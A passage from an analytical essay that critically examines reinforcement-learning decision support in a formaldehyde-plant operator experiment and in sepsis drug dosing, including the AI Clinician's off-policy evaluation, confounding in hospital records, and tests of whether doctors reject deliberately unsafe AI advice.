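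The range and the RL value can also be wrong together, like the tank's control and alarm when they shared a gauge. The diagram's equations come from the same plant model as the simulator in which the agent learned, and the diagram and the agent rely on the same gauges. An error in the model or a gauge can therefore shift the range and the RL value in the same direction. The experiment could not have revealed an error in the plant model, because it used the same simulator.

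The filter also checks one number at a time, so an agent that alternated between 4.1 and 6.9 would pass every check while the operator adjusted the valve back and forth. A live plant would therefore still need interlocks that don't depend on the agent or the diagram.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues do not report how often the range overrode an RL value, so their experiment provides no evidence that the filter prevented any bad advice.

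### Faster reactions

The experiment had 48 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Of these, 23 worked without the decision support and 25 with it. Both groups had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. They trained for an hour and then spent about an hour on the three scenarios. The performance data cover 21 people in each group:

| Mean time in seconds | Without support | With support | Significant difference |
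|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1, reaction | 276 | 107 | Yes |
| Scenario 2, reaction | 267 | 63 | Yes |
| Scenario 3, reaction | 190 | 117 | No |
| Scenario 1, response | 339 | 259 | No |
| Scenario 2, response | 361 | 155 | Yes |
| Scenario 3, response | 788 | 680 | No |

Reaction time runs from the start of the fault until the operator switches the control to manual. RL can hardly be responsible for the large improvement in the first two scenarios, because operators switch to manual when the diagram recommends it and need the agent's number only after they have switched. The system also announces the fault before the alarm goes off, so part of the gain may come from earlier notice, which a more sensitive alarm could provide too.

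In scenario 1, the RL value could affect the response time, which ends when the operator has set the correct nitrogen flow. The supported group was 80 seconds faster on average, but the times varied so much that the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). In scenario 2, the response time ends when the operator switches to the backup supply, a step that again comes from the diagram.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the experiment, also measured how far each operator's setting was from the middle of the range in the written procedure. The supported group was significantly more accurate in scenario 2, where the RL agent recommended a pump power, but not in the other two scenarios. This is the best sign that the agent's number helped, though the diagram's range alone might have had the same effect. The analysis also replaced six missing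 accuracy values with zero, which counts as a perfect score because the scale measures error.

In scenario 3, the fall in response time from 788 to 680 seconds is probably a worse result. Amazu and colleagues define response time in that scenario as how long the operator kept the reactor under control, with a goal of 1,080 seconds. If the table uses the same definition, the supported group lost control nearly two minutes sooner on average, although this difference could easily be chance.

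The supported group also did not fail significantly less often in any scenario. Its outcomes in scenario 2 were less severe, which is a real benefit if the result can be replicated. But the number of shutdowns and overheated reactors matters more for the plant's safety than how soon an operator flips a switch.

Some participants hardly benefited from the advice because they did not use it. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that several participants did not notice the suggestions at once and that some accidentally skipped crucial steps. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and others turned to the system only when they were running out of time. In scenario 3, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none did so exclusively. If a supervisor's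 instruction did not keep their attention on one alarm, a suggestion box is unlikely to hold it either.

### What the operators knew about the plant

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured it in two ways and got different results.

After each scenario, participants filled in the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire about ten aspects of the situation, such as its complexity and how familiar it seemed. The groups did not differ significantly on any of them. During each scenario, participants also answered three questions from the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) about what they had noticed, what they planned to do and what they expected their actions to achieve. The supported group scored significantly lower on SPAM overall and on the monitoring and intervention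 questions.

The live questions are probably the better measure. An operator who missed a falling pressure cannot report missing it on a questionnaire, and may feel well informed because the system has just told them what to do. Still, a low score does not necessarily mean the operator is less capable. Someone who has already received the diagnosis has less reason to work it out and may have a poorer answer ready.

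Abbas and colleagues claim in their abstract that the support increased situation awareness. Their results contradict this, and in the text they describe the supported group's awareness as "effectively lower".

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that people relied too much on the system, whereas those who worked through the procedures took longer but learned more about the situation. Eye-tracking data fit this explanation, since supported participants looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures. Within that group, however, those who acknowledged more suggestions tended to score higher on the live questions, as did those who kept closer to the RL values. If overreliance were the whole explanation, these participants should have scored lowest. The correlations do not refute it, though, because they come from at most 25 people and an exploratory search through dozens of variables.

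Divided attention is another possible cause, because an operator comparing two sets of instructions has less time to look at the tank. Amazu and colleagues saw participants try to follow the suggestions and the procedures at the same time, become confused when the two seemed to conflict, and then stop using the suggestions.

Decision support can reduce failures overall even if it lowers operators' awareness. Suppose unaided operators fail in 10 percent of upsets, correct advice reduces this to 5 percent, and wrong advice raises it to 60 percent because operators no longer know enough to reject it. The support then prevents more failures than it causes as long as its advice is wrong in fewer than about one in 11 upsets. A well-tested system should do better than that on the faults in its model. The risk comes from faults missing from the model, for which the advice may be wrong nearly every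 time.

### The claim of lower workload

Mietkiewicz and colleagues also conclude that the support reduced the operators' workload, but their data provide little evidence for this. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The overall index did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59), and neither did five of the six ratings.

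Of the six ratings, only frustration was significantly lower with support (p = 0.02). Testing six independent ratings at the usual 5 percent level gives about a one in four chance of at least one false positive. A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.008 for each rating, so the frustration result would no longer be significant.

Heart rates were also lower in the supported group, but the difference was only borderline significant, and the comparison did not adjust for differences in people's normal heart rates. Skin conductance and skin temperature, also used as signs of stress, did not differ significantly. The support may well have made the work less frustrating, which has some value, but the evidence does not show that it left operators with more capacity to deal with a second problem.

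### What the design cannot show

No group used the influence diagram without RL, so the experiment compares the whole system with no system and cannot show whether the RL agents were worth adding. A group that saw only the range "4 to 7" could have tested this. If its members had done as well as those who saw the single value "5.6", a plant could leave out the neural networks and would not have to decide how to approve them.

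Like TenneT's operators, the participants never received deliberately wrong advice. The system's first suggestion in scenario 3 did not solve the problem, but it was reasonable to try and did no harm. The experiment measured the benefit of good advice and found a loss of situation awareness, but it did not test how participants would respond to wrong advice, when that loss would be dangerous.

Such a test would be easy to add. In one scenario, the system could recommend a flow between 1 and 3 while the pressure gauge showed that the tank needed more, and the researchers could count how many operators complied. Other researchers have tested how intensive-care clinicians respond to unsafe recommendations. The test would need a fair number of operators, because even if none of 25 followed the wrong advice, the true share who would follow it could be as high as 11 percent.

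Abbas and colleagues make this gap harder to notice by treating the RL agent's value as optimal and counting any departure from it as human error. They point out that people who departed further had worse outcomes. But an operator overwhelmed by alarms would enter poor values and lose control of the reactor even if the agent's advice were mediocre. Their measure would also count it as an error when an operator rightly rejected a bad recommendation.

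Students may also react differently from experienced operators. Of the six participants Abbas and colleagues examined closely, the one who knew the industry best relied on the procedures, while the one who knew it least relied on the suggestions. If this pattern is typical, the people most dependent on the system would be the least able to spot its mistakes. Across the whole experiment, however, participants more familiar with control rooms used the suggestions more, so the evidence conflicts.

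### Four levels of support

The comparison above was part of a larger experiment with 92 participants in four groups of 23. The first group had unsorted alarms and paper procedures. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had the decision support system. *Managing the unexpected* analyses data from 87 of the participants.

In scenario 3, the group with prioritised alarms failed significantly less often than the group without them (p = 0.034). This was one of about 30 comparisons between the two groups, so the result may be due to chance. But prioritising alarms is cheap and easy to understand, and it had a clearer effect on failures in the hardest scenario than the AI support did.

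Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to the data, which disagree about that scenario. They estimate the following chances of success:

| Model | Unsorted alarms, paper | Prioritised alarms, paper | Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | Same, with AI support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

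The Bayesian network estimates that people did best with sorted alarms and paper and did worse with each further tool, while the logistic regression estimates that each tool helped. The steady rise in the second row comes at least partly from the method, because the regression treats the group number, from 1 to 4, as a single quantity, so its estimates can only rise or fall steadily across the groups. The Bayesian network treats the groups as separate categories and can represent a peak in the second group, but this flexibility also makes its estimates more sensitive to chance. With about 20 people per group, neither model can show whether the AI support helped.

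### Predicting which operator will fail

The same models can estimate from the plant's logs whether an operator is likely to fail. The logs record actions such as opening a display or acknowledging an alarm, so the operator need not wear sensors. In repeated tests on data held back from training, the Bayesian network was right 89.5 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for always predicting success. On average, 23 of the 82 runs in a test set ended in failure. The network identified about 18 of these and wrongly predicted failure in between three and four other runs.

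The number of alarms was the best predictor of whether the operator would succeed, followed by the scenario. Reaction time did not help either model. This weakens the experiment's main result, because the support greatly improved reaction time, which had no detectable connection with success.

However, these models use totals for the whole scenario. A plant that is getting out of control sets off more alarms, so the final alarm count is partly a result of the failure. A useful warning would have to rely on data from the first few minutes.

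Abbas and colleagues come closer to this with a hidden Markov model. It assumes that the operator and plant pass through a few conditions that can't be observed directly, each of which makes certain readings and actions more likely. Every second, the model infers the current condition from the logs. When the model used three conditions, one appeared only in runs that ended in failure, sometimes well before the failure. They report an accuracy of 95.8 percent for scenario 3. They identified the failure condition by looking at which participants had failed, so this accuracy needs to be confirmed with new operators.

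The proposed support would depend on whether the model predicts that the operator will cope. If it does, the system would leave the operator in control. Otherwise, it could offer more guidance, check the operator's actions, alert a supervisor or request permission to automate part of the recovery.

Such a system would usually be wrong when it predicted that a competent operator would fail. Suppose it is as accurate as the Bayesian network, which caught 78 percent of failures and gave a false alarm in about 6 percent of successful runs. If trained operators fail in one upset out of 100, the system would correctly predict about 8 failures in 1,000 upsets and wrongly predict about 58, so roughly seven out of eight operators it flags would have managed without help.

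The harm from these false alarms depends on how the system responds. If it asks a supervisor to check on the operator, 58 unnecessary checks take up some of the supervisor's time. If it presses the operator to hand over control, it interrupts 58 people who were handling an emergency correctly, and some may hand over to a policy that is less suited to the situation than they are. Once the policy takes over, nobody can find out whether the operator would have failed, so the evidence needed to improve the predictions is lost.

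The model's inferences may also be wrong for experienced operators, who may open many displays to confirm a diagnosis, whereas a student who opens as many may be lost.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, including the most difficult emergencies. The operator also gets less practice for those emergencies because the automation handles the routine work.

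Operators may lose skill even when a system only recommends steps and they carry them out by hand. In the formaldehyde plant, the operator's hardest task is diagnosis, and the system does that for them. An operator who correctly enters recommended values such as "5.6" for years gets practice in entering numbers but not in diagnosing faults. If a fault then falls outside the system's model, the operator has to diagnose it alone, perhaps for the first time in years. An hour of scenarios is far too short to measure this loss of skill, but the lower scores on the live questions are consistent with how it might begin.

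Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend limiting the support to situations in which time pressure keeps operators from using the procedures properly. When there is enough time, operators should work through the procedures and build up their own understanding, as some participants already did of their own accord. This rule would let operators keep practicing diagnosis and give them a reason to keep looking at the plant.

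The rule has two weaknesses. First, operators have to judge how much time they have, which itself takes situation awareness, and someone who mistakes a fast fault for a slow one may turn to the system too late. Second, the rule reserves the support for the most pressured situations, but the support brought no clear benefit in scenario 3, the most pressured of the three. Operators who rarely used it would also be less familiar with it, and some participants overlooked its suggestions even after an hour of training.

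Regular simulator drills could address part of this. Operators could practise some faults without the support and others with it, including a few in which its advice is wrong. Abbas and colleagues suggest using the system itself to train junior operators. Mietkiewicz and colleagues had similarly suggested that it could serve novices as a "virtual mentor", but they removed the suggestion during peer review because they had not studied it. A trainee who always sees the diagnosis first would get little practice in finding it, so the mentor would at least have to wait until the trainee had made an attempt.

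## Drug doses in intensive care

Operators in the formaldehyde plant could check a recommended flow against a written procedure, but doctors treating sepsis cannot determine from guidelines alone how much of each drug a patient needs. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. It often lowers the blood pressure, which doctors raise with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood. Too much fluid can make organs fail, and too much vasopressor can raise the pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke.

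According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), gave fluids until they stopped helping, and then started vasopressors. Doctors now doubt that one target suits everyone, and they still disagree about how to balance the two treatments. RL might find better doses, but trial and error on patients would be unethical, so researchers apply offline RL to hospital records, which contain many thousands of dosing decisions and their outcomes.

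### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The best-known result is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built from the records of 17,083 admissions at a Boston teaching hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They divided each patient's record into four-hour periods, each described by 48 variables such as vital signs, laboratory results and age. An algorithm then grouped similar periods into 750 states. The policy could choose no dose or one of four dose ranges for each of two drugs, which gave 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

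The program next counted how often patients moved from one state to another. If 40 patients in one state received a certain combination of doses, and 10 of them were in a particular worse state four hours later, it estimated the probability of that change at 25 percent. Dynamic programming then found the combination with the highest expected reward in each state, as it did for ACAS X. But here the probabilities came from records of the treatments doctors had chosen, so misleading patterns in those records could end up in the policy.

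The finished policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Komorowski and colleagues tested it on a second set of records, covering 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. Doctors had given those patients vasopressors 17 percent of the time, and the policy would have done so 30 percent of the time.

The paper claims that the policy would have earned a median score of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. Neither claim comes from treating patients according to the policy. Expectations still grew quickly. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, credits models like the AI Clinician with "immense potential" and cites a fall in mortality from around 13 to around 5 percent.

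### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

Estimating how a new policy would perform from records of other people's decisions is called off-policy evaluation. The AI Clinician's score comes from importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have done. Each patient's weight is a product with one factor for each period:

weight = (p₁ / d₁) × (p₂ / d₂) × (p₃ / d₃) × …

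where p₁ is the probability that the policy would give the recorded dose in the first period, and d₁ is the probability that a doctor would give it in the same state. A policy that always picks one dose has p = 0 for all others, so a single disagreement would discard the whole record. Komorowski and colleagues therefore assumed that the policy gives its preferred dose 99 percent of the time and one of the 24 others the rest of the time.

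Here are five invented patients with three periods each:

| Patient | Doctors' probabilities for the doses given | Periods that match the policy | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 7.8 | Survived |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.05 | 3 | 77.6 | Survived |
| C | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 3 | 4.5 | Died |
| D | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.003 | Died |
| E | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.003 | Died |

Three of the five died, so the doctors' average score is −20. The policy's score is the weighted average, (7.8 + 77.6 − 4.5) × 100 / 89.9 ≈ 90. Patient B has 86 percent of the total weight because B received a dose that the policy would also choose but that doctors rarely give. If B had died, the policy would have scored −83.

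The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted patients would give an estimate of similar precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For these five patients, the effective sample size is about 1.3. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) states that dividing by the total weight, as in this example, makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. More elaborate methods add predictions from a model, but they also depend on the effective sample size.

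Real records are longer, averaging about 14 periods in the Boston data, which makes the problem worse. If doctors chose the policy's dose half the time, independently in each period, only about 5 of 79,073 patients would match it for 14 periods in a row. In practice the choices are not independent. A stable patient who needs no drugs may match throughout, so more records match than this estimate suggests. But many of those records belong to patients who were likely to survive anyway.

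*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tested four modern versions of importance weighting on sepsis records and judged all of them unreliable for evaluating learned policies, because so few patients had a nonzero weight. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) also warn that the effective sample size depends on the policy being evaluated. Three of these researchers had also worked on the AI Clinician.

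The AI Clinician's own score seems to reflect this problem. The study discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per period, and records in the second data set covered 72 hours, or 18 periods, so survival at the end of a full record is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 84.3 points. The policy's median score was 84.5 and its lower quartile 84.3, which would mean that almost nobody died. In fact, 16.4 percent of these patients died in hospital, and the doctors' score of 56.9 is about what that death rate implies after discounting. No choice of doses is likely to prevent nearly every death from sepsis, but a few survivors with most of the weight would produce a score this high.

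### Sicker patients receive more drugs

A larger sample would not cure the other weakness of hospital records, which is that doctors do not hand out drugs at random. Suppose that a vasopressor lowers the risk of death by a fifth and that doctors give it mostly to severely ill patients:

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 8 of 100 (8%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
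| Severely ill | 64 of 160 (40%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All patients | 72 of 260 (28%) | 90 of 740 (12%) |

The drug helps both groups, yet overall it seems to more than double the death rate. This happens because severity affects both the treatment and the outcome, a problem called confounding. A program will learn to give the drug if it can tell the two groups apart, and otherwise will learn to withhold it.

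The AI Clinician's 750 states capture much of the severity of a patient's illness, but not what a doctor sees at the bedside and never records. Gottesman and colleagues describe how these unrecorded observations can make giving fluids early look harmful. They add that confounding is much harder to correct in a series of decisions than in a single one. An early dose changes the measurements that the doctor uses to choose the next dose.

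Confounding could also explain why mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the policy's. For a mildly ill patient, who will probably survive, the doctor may give a dose near zero and the policy may recommend the same. Severely ill patients receive widely varying doses, so their doses tend to be further from any recommendation, and more of them die. Mortality would then rise with the gap between the two doses even if following the policy helped nobody.

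The comparison also averaged the difference in dose over each patient's stay, so someone who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. The developers acknowledge this flaw in a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) nevertheless uses the same kind of comparison to support a later policy, reporting that mortality was mostly lower when doctors' doses were close to the recommended ones.

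Cleaning the data can also add bias. The AI Clinician's developers left out patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn as futile, since those decisions no longer aimed at survival. The exclusion covered patients who had received vasopressors, were off them at the end of the record, and died within 24 hours. A patient who died because a doctor stopped the drug too early would also fit this description. Excluding these deaths but keeping survivors of the same decision makes stopping vasopressors look safer than it was.

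### The dispute over giving no drugs

The 2018 paper also scored, for comparison, a policy that never gave fluid or vasopressors. This policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) asked how leaving septic patients untreated could be better than treating them, and concluded that the model or the scoring was flawed.

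The researchers blamed importance weighting. When doctors do everything right and a very sick patient still dies, the death lowers the doctors' score. But importance weighting gives that patient's record almost no weight when scoring a policy that would have treated the patient differently, so the death barely lowers the policy's score. A policy can therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors on the hardest cases.

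The developers replied that the no-drug policy's score is misleading because weighting discards everyone who received a drug and leaves only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI policy does not benefit in the same way. If it did, it would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

This defence does not answer the criticism, because dynamic programming, not weighting, chose the doses. The developers used the weighted scores only to pick one of the 500 versions and to compare it with the doctors. A policy can recommend plenty of vasopressor and still score well because of a few healthy patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations. By explaining why the no-drug policy scored so well, the developers in effect conceded that the method can rank a dangerous policy above doctors.

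Jeter and colleagues also tried to rebuild the system. In their version, one patient's blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours while the program recommended no treatment. This is weaker evidence because their program was not the AI Clinician. It used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and one-hour periods instead of four-hour ones. Komorowski and colleagues also point out that this patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which suggests unusual circumstances.

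The length of the four-hour periods is a more serious problem. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses at one o'clock, a vasopressor restores it by two, and the average from noon to four is normal. The record then shows a patient with normal blood pressure who received a vasopressor and did well, so a program could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. The developers agree that four hours is coarse and describe it as a compromise with the available data.

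The reply defends the reward more convincingly. Jeter and colleagues wanted the reward to include blood pressure, so that the program would learn the drugs' short-term effects. But according to the reply, randomised trials of different pressure targets found no difference in mortality, and treatments that improve such measurements have sometimes reduced survival. A policy rewarded for normal blood pressure might achieve it with harmful amounts of fluid.

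To show that their model was accurate, the developers simulated 2.5 million patients treated as doctors had treated the real ones. Simulated mortality was 22.47 percent, compared with 22.5 percent in the records. However, this comparison tests the model only on the doses that doctors usually gave. Nian and colleagues' fitted formula matched its data exactly but was badly wrong elsewhere.

Both sides agree that the AI Clinician is not ready for use as a medical device. Its developers describe it as a proof of concept that is "nowhere near ready" for that use.

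### Doses that few patients received

The developers limited the policy to treatments that doctors gave fairly often and excluded any change of state that occurred fewer than five times. This rules out extreme departures from practice, but five patients are too few to judge a dose reliably. About 19 percent of the Boston patients died within 90 days. If a rare dose makes no difference and five such patients receive it, the chance that all five survive is 0.81⁵ ≈ 35 percent. If a state has ten such doses, at least one will almost certainly have a perfect record by luck. Training selects the dose with the best results, so it tends to pick a lucky one. The real calculation is less crude because it follows patients through later states, but it favours lucky doses for the same reason.

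Komorowski and colleagues offer as reassurance the fact that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended dose. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, the policy recommended a dose that at most 5 percent of patients had received. Some of these recommendations may be real improvements that most doctors missed, but the records alone aren't enough to distinguish them from doses that looked better by chance.

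Strictly limiting a policy to treatments that doctors gave can keep it from correcting mistakes they share. The policy in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) cannot recommend vasopressors in any state where no doctor gave them. If doctors as a group start these drugs too late, the policy cannot learn to start them earlier than any doctor did.

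### A penalty for dangerous doses

Even without knowing the best dose, doctors can name some that are clearly bad. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and earlier research to define four unsafe decisions, and counted how often doctors had made them:

| Unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | Times doctors made it |
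|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid at a pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| The highest vasopressor dose at a pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid for a patient with low pressure who probably lacks fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| The highest fluid dose for a patient with normal pressure and over 10 litres of excess fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

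They then retrained the AI Clinician with a reward that deducted 30 points for each of these unsafe decisions. Doctors had made 21,489 of them in all. The original policy would have made 20,079, and the retrained policy 18,929, 12 percent fewer than the doctors.

The retrained policy still chose unsafe doses almost 19,000 times because a penalty lowers their score without ruling them out. The rewards for survival and death differ by 200 points, so a 30-point penalty offsets a reduction of about 15 percentage points in the risk of death. If an unsafe dose appears in the records to reduce the risk by more than that, perhaps because of luck or confounding, the policy still chooses it.

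A safety filter that blocked these doses outright would reduce the count to zero, but it would also enforce the definitions where they are wrong. Doctors left very low pressure untreated more than half the time, mostly in patients with less severe organ failure. Festor and colleagues suspect that the doctors deliberately tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well. With a filter, the system would recommend drugs for these patients. It might be better for the system to withhold its advice in such cases and leave the decision to the doctor, as the formaldehyde plant's range check did.

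Festor and colleagues conclude that the added safety reduced performance only slightly, because the retrained policy scored 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. A lower score is expected, since the new reward includes the penalties. But all three scores come from off-policy evaluation, and if surviving is still worth 100 points, a score of 99.5 would again mean that hardly anyone died. The count of unsafe doses is more trustworthy because it doesn't require estimating what would have happened to the patients.

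### Testing doctors with unsafe advice

If a learned policy still recommends some unsafe doses, safety depends on whether doctors refuse them. The formaldehyde experiment did not test whether people refuse unsafe advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested this by deliberately giving doctors bad advice in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025).

The 38 participants, all intensive-care doctors, each saw six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctor examined the patient and prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. A screen then showed doses that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them. The doctor could revise the prescription, ask for a senior colleague's opinion and say whether they would stop the recommended doses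 if a machine were about to give them automatically. Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two contained extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and leaking heart valves.

Doctors stopped 83 percent of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the 152 safe ones. The abstract says that 92 percent of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this figure includes doctors who only asked for a second opinion. A senior colleague would probably have stopped the dose in those cases, but none reviewed them.

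Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79 percent of the unsafe recommendations and senior doctors stopped 83 percent. This difference could easily be due to chance, and one of the figures must be slightly off, since the two rates can't average to the overall 83 percent. Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for seniors. If these requests count as catches, the two groups caught about the same number of unsafe doses, so juniors seem to be a reliable check only if a senior doctor is available.

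Colleagues can also weaken the check. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors then accepted an unsafe dose they would otherwise have stopped.

Whether a doctor stops a dose is also not the only thing that matters, because bad advice can influence a prescription that the doctor still regards as their own. Festor and colleagues measured this as

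influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

If a doctor first prescribes 0.2 units, sees a recommendation of 0.8 and settles on 0.35, the advice has an influence of 0.25, because the dose moved a quarter of the way towards the recommendation. This is true even if the doctor rejected 0.8 as dangerous. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Doctors rejected unsafe advice far more often, but it may have shifted their doses by about the same proportion. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for help, which offsets some of the danger.

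In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), dose recommendations also shifted doctors' prescriptions outside the simulation room, for patients described only on a screen. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) places each doctor's plan on an expert-rated grid of fluid and vasopressor doses, and separates plans that the advice mentioned from those next to them and those further away.

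Explanations did not seem to help doctors catch the errors. The screen gave four kinds of explanation, including the measurements that had supposedly mattered most. Eye tracking worked for 19 of the doctors, who looked at the AI screen 37 percent more often when the advice was unsafe. But they did not look more at the explanations or go back to the chart or monitor to find out what was wrong.

As a layer of protection, these doctors did a little worse than the tank operator in the earlier example, who was assumed to miss one alarm in 10. They failed to stop about one unsafe dose in six, or one in 12 if every request for a second opinion led to a refusal. Catching unsafe doses would probably be harder on a real ward. The participants had no time pressure, knew that nobody had tested the system on current patients, and saw unsafe advice in a third of cases. The errors were also meant to be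 obvious. Other doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93 percent of the safe and unsafe labels, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*.

The participants also had to choose a dose before seeing the advice. Requiring this on a real ward would be a simple safeguard, because a doctor who has already assessed the patient can compare the advice with their own judgment. It might also prevent the loss of situation awareness seen among plant operators, who were given the diagnosis instead of working it out themselves.

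Refusing safe advice can also do harm. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and doctors behaved as in the experiment, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 8 unsafe ones, miss about 2 and stop 287 safe ones. Stopping safe recommendations does no harm if the doctors' own doses are equally good. But if the policy is better than the doctors, they would lose more than a quarter of its benefit, mostly in cases where it differs from current practice and so could improve treatment.

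### When to start vasopressin

Newer research addresses narrower questions. In septic shock, blood pressure stays low despite fluids, and doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used RL to learn when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. They trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

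Every hour, the policy decides only whether to start vasopressin, so it has two actions, compared with the AI Clinician's 25. The reward combines survival with blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The hourly steps and short-term rewards address objections that Jeter and colleagues had raised to the AI Clinician.

The policy would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of the test patients, while doctors started it in 31 percent. It would also have started the drug when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 percent lower when care agreed with the policy than when it did not. If 40 percent of patients died when care differed from the policy, this would correspond to about 35 percent dying when it agreed.

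The size and variety of the data make this stronger evidence than there was for the AI Clinician, but it still concerns how closely the policy agreed with recorded treatment. Few patients were treated exactly as the policy recommended. Of the 2,362 for whom it recommended vasopressin and who received the drug at some point, only 338 (14 percent) received it in the recommended hour.

The records also lacked the source of the infection and the time at which doctors brought that source under control. A team that does this quickly may also start vasopressin early, in which case the drug would get the credit for the team's speed. Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be:

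E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

where R expresses the observed effect as a ratio of risks, here about 1.11. This gives E ≈ 1.46. A hidden factor could therefore explain the whole result if it were linked to both agreement with the policy and survival by a ratio of about 1.46. At the weaker end of the confidence interval, about 1.27 would be enough. Factors of that strength are plausible in intensive care, where a patient's condition affects almost every decision.

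Some of the researchers' checks weakened the result. When they added features of the hospital and unit to the analysis of the largest data set, the odds of death were 13 percent lower, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The association also lost significance when they used two-hour periods, gave the parts of the reward equal weight, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. This doesn't show that the policy is wrong, but a large benefit should depend less on such choices.

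The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the OVISS study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in mortality. Those trials do not refute the learned policy, because the benefit could depend on giving the drug at the right moment. However, *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, a Society of Critical Care Medicine blog post, discusses another study of patient records and concludes that the severity of the shock matters more than any fixed time limit. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care specialist Natalie Achamallah says the OVISS study does not show that RL makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

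Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the team plans to introduce it in clinical settings before expanding nationally. The need for trials extends beyond this policy. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI for sepsis treatment, describes most of the available evidence as retrospective. Good results on old records can also be misleading. Festor and colleagues mention a kidney injury alert that did well on past data but made outcomes worse in use.

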